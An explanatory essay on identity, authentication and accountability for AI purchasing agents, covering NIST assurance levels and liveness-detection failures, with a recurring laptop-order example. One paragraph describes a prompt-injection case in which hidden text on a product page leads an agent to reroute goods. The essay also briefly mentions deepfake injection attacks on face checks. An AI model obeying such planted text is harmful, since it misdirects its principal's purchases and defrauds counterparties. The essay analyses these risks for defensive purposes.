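# Identity and Accountability for AI Agents in Economic Life

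## What is an AI agent's identity, and why does trade need one?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal with little human supervision. People and firms now use agents to shop, pay, negotiate and file requests. An agent's identity consists of the facts that let others tell it apart from other agents and connect it to the person or organisation it acts for. Shops, banks and websites have decades of practice checking such facts about people and companies, but very little practice checking them about agents.

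Suppose a small firm needs new laptops. Its purchasing agent compares prices, picks a supplier the firm has never dealt with, and orders machines for 38,000 euros on thirty days' credit. It leaves the delivery to a second agent, which books a carrier and sends the supplier an address. What reaches the supplier is an order form with a company name, an email address and a promise to pay. From the form the supplier cannot tell:

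- whether a person or a piece of software filled it in;
- who sent the software, since anybody can type a company's name;
- how much the software may spend;
- whom to pursue if the money never arrives.

The message with the delivery address comes from a different agent, and the supplier knows even less about that one.

Several parties are involved in the order. The firm is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A software company runs the agent on its own servers for a monthly fee, which makes it the operator. If the firm ran the agent on its own machines, it would be both principal and operator. The developer is whoever made the model or the agent software. Here, an AI company made the model and the software company made the rest. The supplier is the counterparty, which must decide whether to deal with the agent. For a single order of this size, the supplier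 could call the firm, and probably should. For thousands of orders a day, it would need help from two institutions. An issuer checks facts about an agent or its principal and vouches for them in a credential, a signed statement that the supplier can check. A registry keeps the record that links each agent's identifier to its principal.

In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk prepared for Nordic merchants, Birch (2026) reduces the supplier's problem to three questions: which agent this is, who it is acting for, and whether they told it to do this. Zhuoqun Bian, who runs the enterprise arm of the Chinese payments group Ant, put nearly the same three questions to a business audience in Macau (Gordon, *'Know your agent'*, 2026). Both lists end with permission and omit the question of whom to pursue if the deal goes wrong, which matters most to a supplier who ships before being paid.

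Much trade doesn't require identification. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing up a workshop on the laws, protocols and institutions that agents will need, point out that people show identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and they want the requirements for agents to rise with the stakes in the same way. If the laptop firm paid in full before dispatch, and nobody could reverse the payment, the supplier would have little reason to ask who was buying. It needs to know because it gives thirty days' credit, and for that month it has only a claim against whoever is responsible for the order. It would also need to know if the firm paid by card, since a cardholder can dispute the charge later. Birch holds that merchants who cannot answer all three questions cannot manage fraud or disputes, which seems right for credit and card sales but too strong for goods paid for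 in advance. He also notes that both sides have to check each other, so the firm's agent needs to know whether the supplier is a real business and whether the bank account on the invoice belongs to it.

### How much agents already buy

Counts of automated traffic give the biggest numbers but have the least to do with trade. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than a fifth of the web, found that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026. The French security group Thales put the bot share at 53%, as Osmonbekov reported in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026). The gap between the two figures means little, because no company sees the whole web and no standard measure exists. Cloudflare's *AI Insights* page breaks down webpage requests by type of client. A request may come from a search engine's crawler, a price scraper or a program that gathers text for training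 models. Among the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, training accounted for 52% of requests, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*.

Agents are the fastest-growing part of the automated traffic in Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) separates agents from crawlers, which makes it possible to measure their share of traffic. It covers only the company's customers' sites and counts as agents only systems that navigate pages, fill in forms and carry out transactions. Agent traffic on those sites grew by 7,851% in 2025, but from such a low base that in December it was still only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, which excludes ordinary bots. Over the year, 77% of agent activity was on product and search pages and 2.3% was on checkout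 pages. Those shares are now a year old, and they probably missed some agents even then, because agents that use a browser the way a person does often evade detection.

Purchases by agents have to be counted separately from visits that come through AI services. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American shopping sites was 91% higher on Cyber Monday 2026 than a year before, but this traffic consisted of people who clicked on a link in an AI service and then shopped for themselves. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from the fraud-prevention company Forter, counts only orders that an agent completed. Between 26 and 30 November, these orders were at 197 times the level of the previous peak season and averaged $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Forter doesn't give the number of orders, so the multiple could be based on very few orders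 in the previous season. The average looks sound, because Meta told investors that purchases by its agent Muse came to more than $200 each, as Birch relates, and Forter's own average for Muse over ninety days was $229.

How agents check out matters more for identity than how often they do. Some use a commerce protocol, in which the store hands the agent its checkout. Others use the store's ordinary pages, filling the cart and the forms as a shopper would. Agents placed 15% of their orders on Forter's network through ordinary pages in the week of 7 September, and 80% in the week of 23 November, after Muse had arrived. A shop that relies on the form alone therefore knows less about its agent customers than it did in the summer.

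The number of different agents is also growing. About 200 of them pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, as Konrad reported in *Data* (2026). None of these counts separates out purchases between firms, and the laptop order would be unusual among the purchases Forter sees, since only 4% of them exceeded 1,000 dollars. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook told Osmonbekov that agents cannot yet participate fully in the online economy because nobody has solved payments and liability for them. PitchBook estimates that about 1% of the work firms could plausibly hand to agents now goes through them.

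### Five things that go by the name of identity

A product sold as "agent identity" may do any of five jobs, and doing one well does not guarantee that it does another well.

Identification means specifying which agent a message concerns, for example with a label such as "purchasing agent 7 of such-and-such a firm". But anyone can copy a label. Web crawlers identify themselves with a line of text in each request. HUMAN Security compared those lines with where the requests came from and found that a significant portion of those naming ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity came from somebody else's machines. Sites that accepted those requests were relying on identification alone, without verifying the sender.

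Authentication tests whether the sender is entitled to the label, usually by requiring proof that it holds a secret. If the laptop firm's agent passes, the supplier knows that the order came from purchasing agent 7, but not that the firm limits the agent to 10,000 euros per order or that this order is 28,000 euros above that limit.

Authorization is the permission itself, which sets what the agent may do, up to what amount and for how long. Suppose the firm did allow 40,000 euros, but five of its agents share one API key, a secret string that gives a program access to a service. One agent orders the laptops twice. Each order is within the permission, and the log shows the same key for both, so nobody can tell which agent made the mistake or on whose instructions. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% of organisations running their agents on shared keys, against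 21.9% that give agents their own identities. If an agent logs in with an employee's password, the log names the employee instead of the agent.

Attribution traces an act back to the agent that did it and the principal behind it. It can succeed without any identifier, through ordinary detective work, as when investigators traced a 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face to agents belonging to OpenAI. But successful attribution doesn't guarantee compensation. If the trail from the laptop order ends at a shell company with no staff and an empty bank account, the credential is what Birch calls "a well-signed statement about nobody", and the supplier has a complete record of the order but cannot collect payment.

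Accountability means that some person or organisation has to answer for what an agent does, by paying, repairing the damage or accepting a penalty. It depends on law and assets as well as records. A supplier can have accountability without identifying the agent, for instance when an insurer or a marketplace has promised to cover unpaid orders no matter who placed them.

### Keys, certificates and tokens

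Most schemes for authenticating software rest on public-key signatures. The agent's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. From the private key and the text of the order it computes a third number, the signature:

signature = Sign(private key, order)

The supplier then runs a check that needs no secret:

Verify(public key, order, signature) = yes or no

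Verification succeeds only if the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that text. It fails if someone along the way changes 38,000 to 83,000 or replaces the delivery address.

A valid signature doesn't show who owns the key that made it. A certificate links the key to its owner through a statement, signed by an issuer, that a given public key belongs to a given firm or agent. To check the certificate, the supplier needs only the issuer's public key in advance, much as a web browser comes with the keys of the bodies that vouch for websites. The supplier can confirm that the issuer signed the statement, but not that anyone at the issuer checked the facts first, so it has to rely on the issuer's diligence.

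Software mostly uses tokens for day-to-day access. After a login or an approval, a service gives the agent a string of characters to present with each request in place of a password. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, including a thief who copies it from a log file. A token tied to a key is harder to abuse. The service records which public key belongs with the token and requires a fresh signature from the matching private key with each request, so the thief needs the private key too.

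Credentials and tokens normally carry an expiry date. Revocation means cancelling one before that date, say because the firm has dismissed its software provider or found that someone stole a key. A counterparty can check expiry against a clock, but it can detect a revocation only by asking the issuer or consulting a list of cancelled credentials before relying on the one presented. For this reason, engineers often prefer tokens that last a few minutes. In the laptop order, however, a token that expires after ten minutes doesn't help a supplier who wants to confirm, three weeks later, that the buyer still stands behind the delivery.

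None of these tools protects against prompt injection, in which someone plants text in what an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. A product page might contain an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for purchasing agents to send all goods to a warehouse in another country. If the laptop agent obeys, it signs the altered order with its own key under its own valid token, and the order passes every check the supplier runs. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the certificates companies issue to running programs establish that a trusted process is communicating but don't guarantee what it will do next.

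### How an agent differs from a person or a company

A person's identity is tied to their body. Each person has only one, it changes slowly, and officials can compare it with a photograph or a fingerprint. A company instead has an entry in a public register, directors, an address and usually a bank account. Companies can merge and split, but the filings take weeks and leave a paper trail. An AI agent has nothing comparable to identify it unless someone builds it.

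It is not obvious what the word "agent" should refer to. Otsuka and colleagues separate four layers. In the laptop case, these would be the trained model, which many other agents also use; the instructions, tools and credentials that make it this firm's purchasing agent; the process running on one server when the order was placed; and the authority the firm has delegated to the agent. The supplier has some interest in all four, but its claim for 38,000 euros depends on the last. Knowing which product placed the order helps it very little. Muse placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network in late November, and a shop that recognises Muse learns about as much about the buyer as it would from the make of the buyer's phone.

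Copying causes the most direct problem. An operator can duplicate an agent in moments, including its keys, and both copies can then produce equally valid signatures. Unless the key is held in hardware that prevents it from being extracted, a counterparty cannot verify that it is dealing with the only copy. Copies can also exceed the spending limit a principal intended, since two copies that each respect a cap of 40,000 euros can spend 80,000 between them. Hadfield and colleagues add that agents can fork into diverging versions or merge with other agents, and any identifier scheme needs a rule for which descendant keeps the name and permissions.

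The same workshop asked for identifiers that would suit an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds as well as one that exists for 20 years. A short-lived agent may be gone before the supplier has opened the order. Many agents also keep no memory between sessions, so a dispute over the laptops cannot start with asking the buyer what happened, as it would with an employee. Resolving it depends on whether someone kept a record at the time.

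An agent's behavior can also change while its credentials stay the same. The operator may replace the underlying model or rewrite the instructions, and the name, key and certificate will all remain valid. Even without such changes, the same input can lead to different outputs. A check made when the agent enrolled is therefore weaker evidence about its conduct today than the same check on a person would be. Many agents also run on the same model, so a trick that works on one has a fair chance of working on the others, whoever they work for. The number of software accounts already strains record-keeping. One analysis of 27 million of them in companies, cited by Otsuka and colleagues, found 144 for every human account, though it covered all software accounts, not only agents.

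An agent also has no legal personality today and no assets to seize, so the supplier cannot sue it and has to bring any claim against a person or an organisation.

Researchers disagree about how much of the existing identity system can be kept, given these differences. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that the system built for humans can't be extended to agents, and that agents need one designed from first principles. Hadfield and colleagues think a workable system could begin without a new law or public body, with industry adopting standards that already exist or have been proposed. The two positions differ more in tone than in substance. Otsuka and colleagues themselves judge authentication to be the most mature part of the field, and find the worst gaps where one agent passes authority to another. In the laptop purchase, the firm at the end of the trail is an ordinary company, which the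 supplier can look up and, if necessary, sue. The new and difficult part is linking that company to the process on a rented server that placed an order in its name.

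## What do identity proofing levels teach?

Before a bank or a benefits office opens an account for someone online, it usually checks that the person exists and is who they claim to be. This is called identity proofing, and it is the oldest of the practices that agent identity might borrow from. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the most detailed rules for it. NIST issued the current edition, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4), in July 2025, after nearly four years of work and nearly 6,000 public comments. Federal agencies have to follow it, and private firms may. NIST wrote the rules for people, so they are more useful for checking whoever is behind the laptop firm's agent than for checking the agent itself.

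### From a document to a person

The proofing volume of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) divides identity proofing into resolution, validation and verification. Suppose the owner of the laptop firm applies for a credential that will let her enrol the purchasing agent. In resolution, the issuer works out which person she claims to be. It collects one or two documents and a few facts, such as her name, date of birth, address and a government number, until they single out one person among everyone it serves. In validation, the issuer checks that the documents are genuine and compares the facts with a reliable record, such as a licensing authority's database.

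A thief carrying the owner's real driving licence would pass both steps. Verification is meant to catch the thief by testing whether the applicant is the document's owner. The issuer can compare the applicant's face with the portrait, or post a code to her address and ask her to enter it. NIST doesn't let issuers verify applicants by asking questions about their past.

Documents count as fair, strong or superior evidence. Fair evidence comes from a body with formal procedures for checking identity, such as a bank or a phone company. Strong evidence also carries a portrait or other biometric, and its issuing body is subject to regular outside oversight. Superior evidence adds data with a digital signature, as in an electronic passport, and the holder must have enrolled with an attendant present. The identity assurance levels (IALs) build on these grades:

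- **IAL1** takes one piece of evidence. The issuer validates all the core facts and checks that the evidence belongs to the applicant, which can be as light as sending a code to her phone. Comparing faces is optional. The level is meant to stop mass automated enrolment and invented identities.
- **IAL2** takes one superior document, or two documents of which at least one is strong. A remote applicant has to show that every document is hers, through a face comparison, a posted code or a login to a related account. This guards against stolen documents, simple forgeries and attacks on a chosen victim.
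- **IAL3** takes the same documents as IAL2, but the applicant has to go to a site that the issuer controls. A trained member of staff attends, in the room or by video link to a kiosk, and the issuer keeps a biometric sample.

Summaries often get IAL1 wrong. Rolling Thunder Security's *NIST SP 800-63A Rev. 4*, for example, describes it as a self-asserted identity that needs no proofing, which was the definition in the 2017 edition. NIST has since redefined IAL1 as a new level that requires checks, and accounts without proofing now fall below the scale. Both definitions are still in use because organisations are still moving to the new edition. A working group published a guide to the transition only in July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *ATARC publishes implementation guide for NIST SP 800-63-4*. A supplier who receives a credential marked "IAL1" therefore needs to know which edition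 the issuer followed, because under the 2017 edition the issuer may have checked nothing.

### Why there are three scales

Before 2017, NIST graded proofing, authentication and federation together on a single scale. It now grades them separately because they fail in different ways. The owner of the laptop firm could prove her identity in person at IAL3 and then leave the agent's private key on a server that six contractors can read. Her identity proofing would still be sound, but the supplier couldn't use it to determine who had used the key.

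Authentication assurance levels (AALs) grade the strength of a login. A password can be enough for AAL1. AAL2 requires two different kinds of factor, such as something the user knows and something the user has. AAL3 requires a phishing-resistant login that uses a private key nobody can export from its device, together with a password or some way of unlocking the key.

In federation, one organisation logs a person in and sends the result to another in a message, as when a shop lets customers sign in with their Google account. Federation assurance levels (FALs) grade how secure this exchange is. FAL1 protects against forged messages, and FAL2 also protects against an attacker who inserts a message into someone else's login. FAL3 is for cases where an attacker may have compromised the organisation that logs the person in.

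A service can need a high level on one scale and none on another. A support forum for patients may need strong logins but not its users' names. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* describes a low-risk service for which IAL1 and FAL1 seem sufficient, but which needs AAL2 because users can see personal information.

### Choosing a level by the harm of an error

Under NIST's method, an organisation first describes its service and groups its users by what they can do there. For each group, it considers what would happen if an impostor got in. NIST names five kinds of harm: failure of the organisation's own work, loss of reputation, exposure of information, financial loss, and danger to life, health or the environment. The organisation rates each harm low if the effect would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. It then combines the ratings, for example by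 taking the worst, and the result indicates level 1, 2 or 3 on each scale that applies. For federation, a high rating leads to a further assessment, which may result in FAL2.

These are only starting levels. The organisation must then assess how the checks would affect privacy and honest users who cannot pass them. It may change a level or substitute another control, but it must record its reasons.

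Losing 38,000 euros' worth of laptops would be a limited loss for a national distributor and a serious one for a family business, so two suppliers could reasonably ask the same buyer for different proofing levels. NIST's descriptions of typical users at each level put people who could commit financial fraud directly through the service at IAL2. A buyer who can obtain goods on credit fits that description, while one who only asks for prices needs no proofing. One supplier can treat these buyers differently because the method considers each group of users separately.

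The method works less well when the harm is spread out. Someone who steals the purchasing agent's credential could order from two hundred suppliers in an afternoon. Each supplier would assess only its own possible loss and might correctly rate it as low. NIST advises organisations to consider how many people a failure would affect, but a supplier can't see the other 199 orders. The issuer is better placed to set a minimum level for credentials that work everywhere.

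The European Union's eIDAS regulation of 2014 grades electronic identity as low, substantial or high. A low credential reduces the risk of misuse, a substantial one reduces it substantially, and a high one is meant to prevent it. Enrolment, credential management and login must all meet the stated level, so a counterparty learns the minimum but not which parts exceed it. NIST's separate scales are more informative in this respect. The EU rules have an advantage for trade because they cover companies as well as people. They also set requirements for the link between a company's credential and the person who uses it, including that the link can be suspended or revoked. These requirements are the closest precedent in either scheme for connecting an agent to its principal.

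### Which link to strengthen

Grading by consequence carries over to agents with little change. Grading each link separately carries over too, and a small calculation shows how much it matters. The figures are illustrative and assume that the errors are independent. Suppose that an issuer identifies the wrong principal 1% of the time, that the agent's key is in a thief's hands 2% of the time, and that the credential misstates the agent's authority 5% of the time. The chance that everything the supplier relies on is true is

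0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.922, or 92.2%.

The table shows the effect of cutting one error to a tenth while leaving the others alone.

| Error reduced | Chance that all three links hold |
|---|---|
| None | 92.2% |
| Wrong principal, from 1% to 0.1% | 93.0% |
| Stolen key, from 2% to 0.2% | 93.9% |
| Misstated authority, from 5% to 0.5% | 96.5% |

Much better proofing raises the total by less than one percentage point. Even perfect proofing would leave it at 93.1%, because the other two errors would remain.

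In practice the errors would not be independent. An intruder in the firm's administrator account could steal the key and raise the spending limit in the same session. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, all three links would hold 95% of the time, and better proofing would add nothing. If they never overlapped, better proofing would raise the figure from 92.0% to 92.9%. On these numbers, a firm with money for one improvement should spend it on authority, whatever the overlap. Real error rates could change the answer, but it would still depend more on which link is weakest than on which is most familiar.

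NIST doesn't grade authority. Temoshok and colleagues leave decisions about what a person is entitled to outside the guidelines, and a high Federation Assurance Level (FAL) means only that a statement arrived intact, not that it was correct when written.

A counterparty can judge the links separately only if the credential describes them separately. NIST requires an issuer that offers several routes to IAL2 to record which one an applicant took and make that available to the organisations that rely on the result. If the applicant avoided automated face comparison, the issuer must also record whether it used a posted code or a visual check, because a relative can intercept a letter. An agent's credential could likewise state how the issuer identified the principal, where the key is stored and who confirmed the spending limit, instead of just saying "verified agent".

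### Honest people who fail the checks

Stricter proofing keeps out some impostors but also some genuine applicants. The best measurement of the second effect comes from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the federal government. With university researchers, it tested products that compare a photographed identity document with a selfie. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people who took part between August 2023 and April 2024. Participants used a mobile phone to photograph an identity card and their own face for each of five commercial products, in random order, and were not told whether they had passed. The researchers reviewed the transactions by hand to remove fraudulent ones, so a rejection almost always meant a product had turned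 away a genuine person with a genuine document.

The best product wrongly rejected 10.5% of participants. Three others rejected 14.3%, 14.6% and 15.8%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. These rates cover the entire process, including the photography, the document check, the face comparison and the test for a live person. Earlier research mostly ran face-matching software on existing collections of photographs, so it didn't account for bad lighting, old phones and users who hold the card at the wrong angle.

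To compare groups, the researchers resampled the participants 1,000 times and used the largest deviations of any group to set a margin of error for each product. One product rejected Black participants and participants with darker skin more often than its margin allowed, and another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often. The best product had no group outside its margin of 4.5 percentage points.

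That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the study's margins are wide. NIST now requires that a face-matching system perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than it does overall. If the same rule applied to the whole process, the product with a 14.3% rejection rate could reject at most 17.9% of any group, but the study would have flagged a group only if its rejection rate exceeded 22.2%. Three products came close to their upper limits for people with the darkest skin, a group of only 576.

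The overall rates may be too low, since the researchers left out everyone who gave up before finishing all five products, and those people probably found the technology harder to use. The published results don't show how many impostors each product let through, so a low rejection rate could mean that a product works well or that it is lax. The results also don't break down failures by step. GSA planned to analyze that further, along with whether owners of newer or more expensive phones pass more often.

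NIST's final rules allow errors of about this size. A document checker may reject up to one genuine document in ten, and a face-matching system up to one genuine match in a hundred. If the errors were independent, a product at both limits would reject 10.9% of honest applicants on a single attempt, which is close to the rate of the best product in the GSA study.

Such rates make a second route essential. Temoshok and colleagues require issuers to handle complaints about failed or delayed proofing through a process that applicants can easily find and use. They also recommend trusted referees, who are staff trained to decide a case on its circumstances. A referee might help someone who is homeless, has a disability or lost their papers in a flood. Applicants may also bring someone to vouch for them, if that person has passed proofing at the same level or higher.

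Redress would matter at least as much for agents. A principal rejected by a widely used issuer could lose access to every shop that relies on it, whereas a buyer turned away by one shop can try another. The principal might not know why if her agent reports only that the purchase failed. People also need a remedy when someone else enrols in their name. NIST requires issuers to notify each newly proofed person at a validated address and explain how to dispute the enrolment if they never took part. An issuer of agent credentials could do much the same by writing to the laptop firm, at its address in the company register, whenever someone enrols an agent on its behalf. This would cost very little and would catch an impostor before the first invoice arrived.

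### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Proofing the owner is worth the effort because an issuer can check her once and rely on the result for years. Her birth date will never change, and her face will change slowly. If she later needs a higher level, NIST advises the issuer not to repeat the checks she has already passed. But an operator can change an agent's model, tools or instructions at any time, so a check on the purchasing agent could be out of date within days.

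The steps also lose much of their meaning for software. Resolution singles out one individual, but an agent can have any number of identical copies. Validation compares a claim with an authoritative record, but no licensing authority keeps records of purchasing agents. An issuer could approximate verification by asking the agent to sign a message with its key, but this would show only that the sender has the key.

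The authentication scale transfers better to agents, because AAL3 already depends on a key that can't be exported from its device, and a server can hold such a key as well as a phone can. The scale's use of several factors is harder to transfer. A thief has to attack two places to get both the password in a person's memory and the security key in her pocket, but an agent's password and key are both data on a machine, often the same one, so one intruder can take both. An agent with two secrets might therefore satisfy a checklist for AAL2 without gaining the protection a second factor gives a person.

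NIST doesn't present the levels as a test for software. It defines a person as a natural person only, which excludes both companies and agents, and it notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication or programs that use a service on someone's behalf. The supplier could learn from an IAL2 credential that the owner is a real person with a particular name. It would still need other evidence to establish that her company exists, who controls it, and that she may commit it to a debt of 38,000 euros.

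### Proposals for agent assurance levels

Some companies want to extend the levels to agents anyway. SpruceID, which makes software for digital credentials, proposes giving every agent a unique identifier tied to the organisation that owns it, the setting it works in, what it may do, and a chain of delegation that ends with a responsible legal person. The agent's cryptographic identity would rest on validated hardware and software and draw on NIST's assurance levels. An unpaid supplier would benefit most from the requirement that the chain end with a legal person. The levels would need adapting, however, because NIST's proofing scale has no level for a change of model or instructions.

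NextgenID's *IAL3 and the Identity Assurance Problem in Agentic AI* argues that an agent cannot have an identity level. The credentials it presents are records that a human authorized something, so the human is the one to proof. This argument fits NIST's definitions and avoids the problem of proofing an agent that keeps changing. The paper's recommendation to proof that human at IAL3 is harder to justify. NextgenID sells identity proofing, and its recommendation would require the owner of a small firm to visit a supervised site before her software could buy office supplies, which abandons the principle of matching the check to the possible harm. In the illustrative calculation above, a tenfold improvement in identifying the principal also made less difference than the same improvement in either of the other links.

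NIST's own concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), describes a project that will apply the 2025 guidelines where they are relevant. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out in *Shaping the future of AI security* that the project is not aimed at outside agents from untrusted sources, although later stages may cover them. The laptop firm's agent falls into this category for the supplier.

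A more basic objection applies to any scale built on identity. Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a response to NIST's paper, argues that an agent can pass every authentication check, stay within its permissions and still do harm through the way it behaves. It calls for separate certification of agents' behavior. The objection is right that identity levels can't prevent this kind of harm. If the purchasing agent misreads a request and orders forty laptops for a firm with nine employees, no level of proofing will stop the order as long as the total is below the agent's spending limit. But the levels do affect what happens afterwards, because a supplier that knows which firm placed the order, and how well the issuer checked this, can call the owner before dispatch or send her the bill.

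## What do failures of liveness detection teach?

An issuer that compares an applicant's face with the portrait on her driving licence learns only that two pictures match. Someone who has stolen the licence of the laptop firm's owner can probably find photographs of her online, so a match alone does little to keep the thief out. Liveness detection also tests whether the face belongs to a live person who is present. Researchers have measured its failures in unusual detail. These failures are relevant to agents because a supplier dealing with an agent, like the issuer, has to judge a stranger from data that the stranger's own device sends.

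### In front of the camera and behind it

The owner might enrol her purchasing agent by opening the issuer's website on her phone, photographing her licence and then turning the camera on herself. The phone sends a picture or short video to the issuer's server, where software compares her face with the portrait on the licence and looks for signs that no live person was in front of the camera. A passive test uses the picture alone, while an active test checks whether she follows an instruction, such as to turn her head or smile.

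In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photo, a video on a tablet or a silicone mask. In an injection attack, someone feeds false data into the system behind the camera, so the server receives a video the phone's camera never recorded. The edge of a tablet can give away a presentation attack, but an injected video has no such edge, so the issuer also needs evidence about the device and the connection. Active tests, which give the person an unexpected instruction, are not enough either. A pre-recorded fake cannot respond to the instruction, but a live face swap can, because the false face copies the movements of the person behind it, as Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*.

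Hong Kong police described a fraud against such checks in February 2024. Between July and September 2023, fraudsters used eight lost identity cards to make 90 loan applications and register 54 bank accounts. Deepfakes of the cardholders deceived the face checks on at least 20 occasions. The owners had already reported all eight cards lost, so lenders with access to a list of lost cards could have stopped the group without checking faces. At the same briefing, the police discussed a larger fraud, which Firc and colleagues also cite. A finance worker transferred 25 million dollars after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer, and the only liveness check on the call was the worker's own recognition of the face.

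### Two error rates

The international standard for testing presentation attack detection, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines two error rates:

- Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) = attacks that the system takes for genuine ÷ all attacks
- Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) = genuine presentations that the system takes for attacks ÷ all genuine presentations

The software scores each picture, and the issuer sets the score at which it refuses people. A stricter setting lets fewer attacks through but turns away more honest applicants. Either error rate means little without the other, since a system that refused everyone would achieve a perfect APCER by letting no attacks through.

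Suppose a million people apply to an issuer and 0.5% of them are attackers. The system accepts 2% of attacks and rejects 5% of genuine users:

5,000 × 0.02 = 100 attackers pass

995,000 × 0.05 = 49,750 honest people fail

The system also stops 4,900 attackers, so about 91% of the people it turns away are honest. An issuer that treated every refusal as fraud would usually be wrong.

Each of these figures is for a single try. If tries were independent, an attacker would pass at least once in *n* tries with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which reaches 64% at 50 tries.

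| Tries allowed | Attackers who pass | Honest people who fail every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 49,750 |
| 3 | 294 | 124 |
| 50 | 3,179 | 0 |

On these assumptions, two extra tries let in almost every honest applicant, but also 194 more attackers. Unlimited tries let in most attackers. Real tries are not independent, since an honest applicant with an old phone in a dim kitchen may fail for the same reason each time, and an attacker can learn from each refusal. A limit also has to apply to each identity across all issuers, because fifty issuers that each allow one try give an attacker the same 64% chance of getting in. The Hong Kong group used only eight cards for its 144 applications, a pattern lenders could see only by comparing records.

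### Tests against known attacks

How many attacks get through depends heavily on their type. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers for NIST. They used about 20,000 attack attempts of nine types and 21,000 genuine images, none of which the developers could see. With each algorithm set to reject 1% of genuine images, four algorithms caught every photo on paper or a screen, and the best algorithm for silicone masks caught every mask. For one type that NIST didn't name, the best algorithm missed 13% of impersonation attempts. An issuer would have had to reject 20% of genuine images to reduce those misses to 1%, even with the most suitable algorithm.

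NIST published descriptions only of the attack types that several developers could detect. All nine types were already public knowledge, so developers had a chance to prepare for them, yet some still defeated every algorithm much of the time. A small variation on the photo attack raised the error rates of all the algorithms. Passing such a test is therefore good evidence that an algorithm can detect the attacks tested, but weak evidence that it can detect new ones. Pooling the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation.

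The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran its tests with people and phones, whereas NIST used stored images. The first DHS trial involved 660 volunteers, more than 1,200 attacks and 21 systems, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Two of the six active systems and two of the fifteen passive ones stopped every attack. On attacks with screens and printouts, the median error rate was 2%, but one system's was 88%. The median passive system rejected no honest users, while the median active system accepted only 85% of them. Active systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of people aged 46 and over.

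DHS ran a second trial in 2025, with performance thresholds fixed in advance. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of twelve passive systems met the threshold for accepting honest users, but only one met the threshold for stopping attacks. Three of the six active systems met the attack threshold. The successful passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. An active system from Idemia Public Security, also among the best in the trial, accepted 3.3% and rejected 4.8%, and took 23 seconds, compared with 2.3 for Paravision's. Among the million applicants above, Paravision's system would pass 85 attackers and refuse fewer than 5,000 honest people, while Idemia's would pass 165 and refuse about 47,800.

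Even good products do worse outside the laboratory. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, photographed 634 paid volunteers with three models of phone and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of genuine users. The researchers counted a system as acceptable if it rejected fewer than 3% on its worst phone. In office lighting with staff to help, seven of the nine met that benchmark. When volunteers took their own pictures with an automatic app, four did. In low light, only one did. One system rejected nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of people on an iPhone and 4% on a Samsung phone. An applicant rejected by that system would probably fail again with the same iPhone in the same room, so a route that avoids the camera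 would help more than extra tries. The study measured only how often the systems rejected genuine users, not whether those that rejected more of them also caught more attackers.

### Attacks behind the camera

Ngan and colleagues left injection attacks out of their evaluation, and Firc and colleagues note that injection through a false camera is outside the scope of ISO/IEC 30107-3. An issuer can therefore hold a valid test report under that standard and have no evidence about injected video.

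The existing evidence suggests that injecting false media is easier than showing it to the camera. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) tested ten commercial services that estimate a visitor's age from a selfie. Showing false media to the camera on a screen deceived five of them, while two methods of injecting false video deceived nine and seven. A service counted as deceived if any of several kinds of media got through within three tries, so these counts are not error rates. Age checks are also easier to deceive than identity proofing, since an attacker has to look like an adult, not like a particular person. But the comparison between showing and injecting media still holds, because both were tested on the same ten services. At two of the services, a defence blocked one injection method but failed against the other, so an issuer has to secure the whole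 path from the lens to the server.

In an experiment on identity checks, Firc and colleagues recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 with a live face swap, using six volunteers and two face-swap tools. Their system, which combined passive detection with random instructions, accepted two of the attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few sessions, the true acceptance rate for attacks could plausibly be as high as 10%. The researchers also left out sessions that ran out of time.

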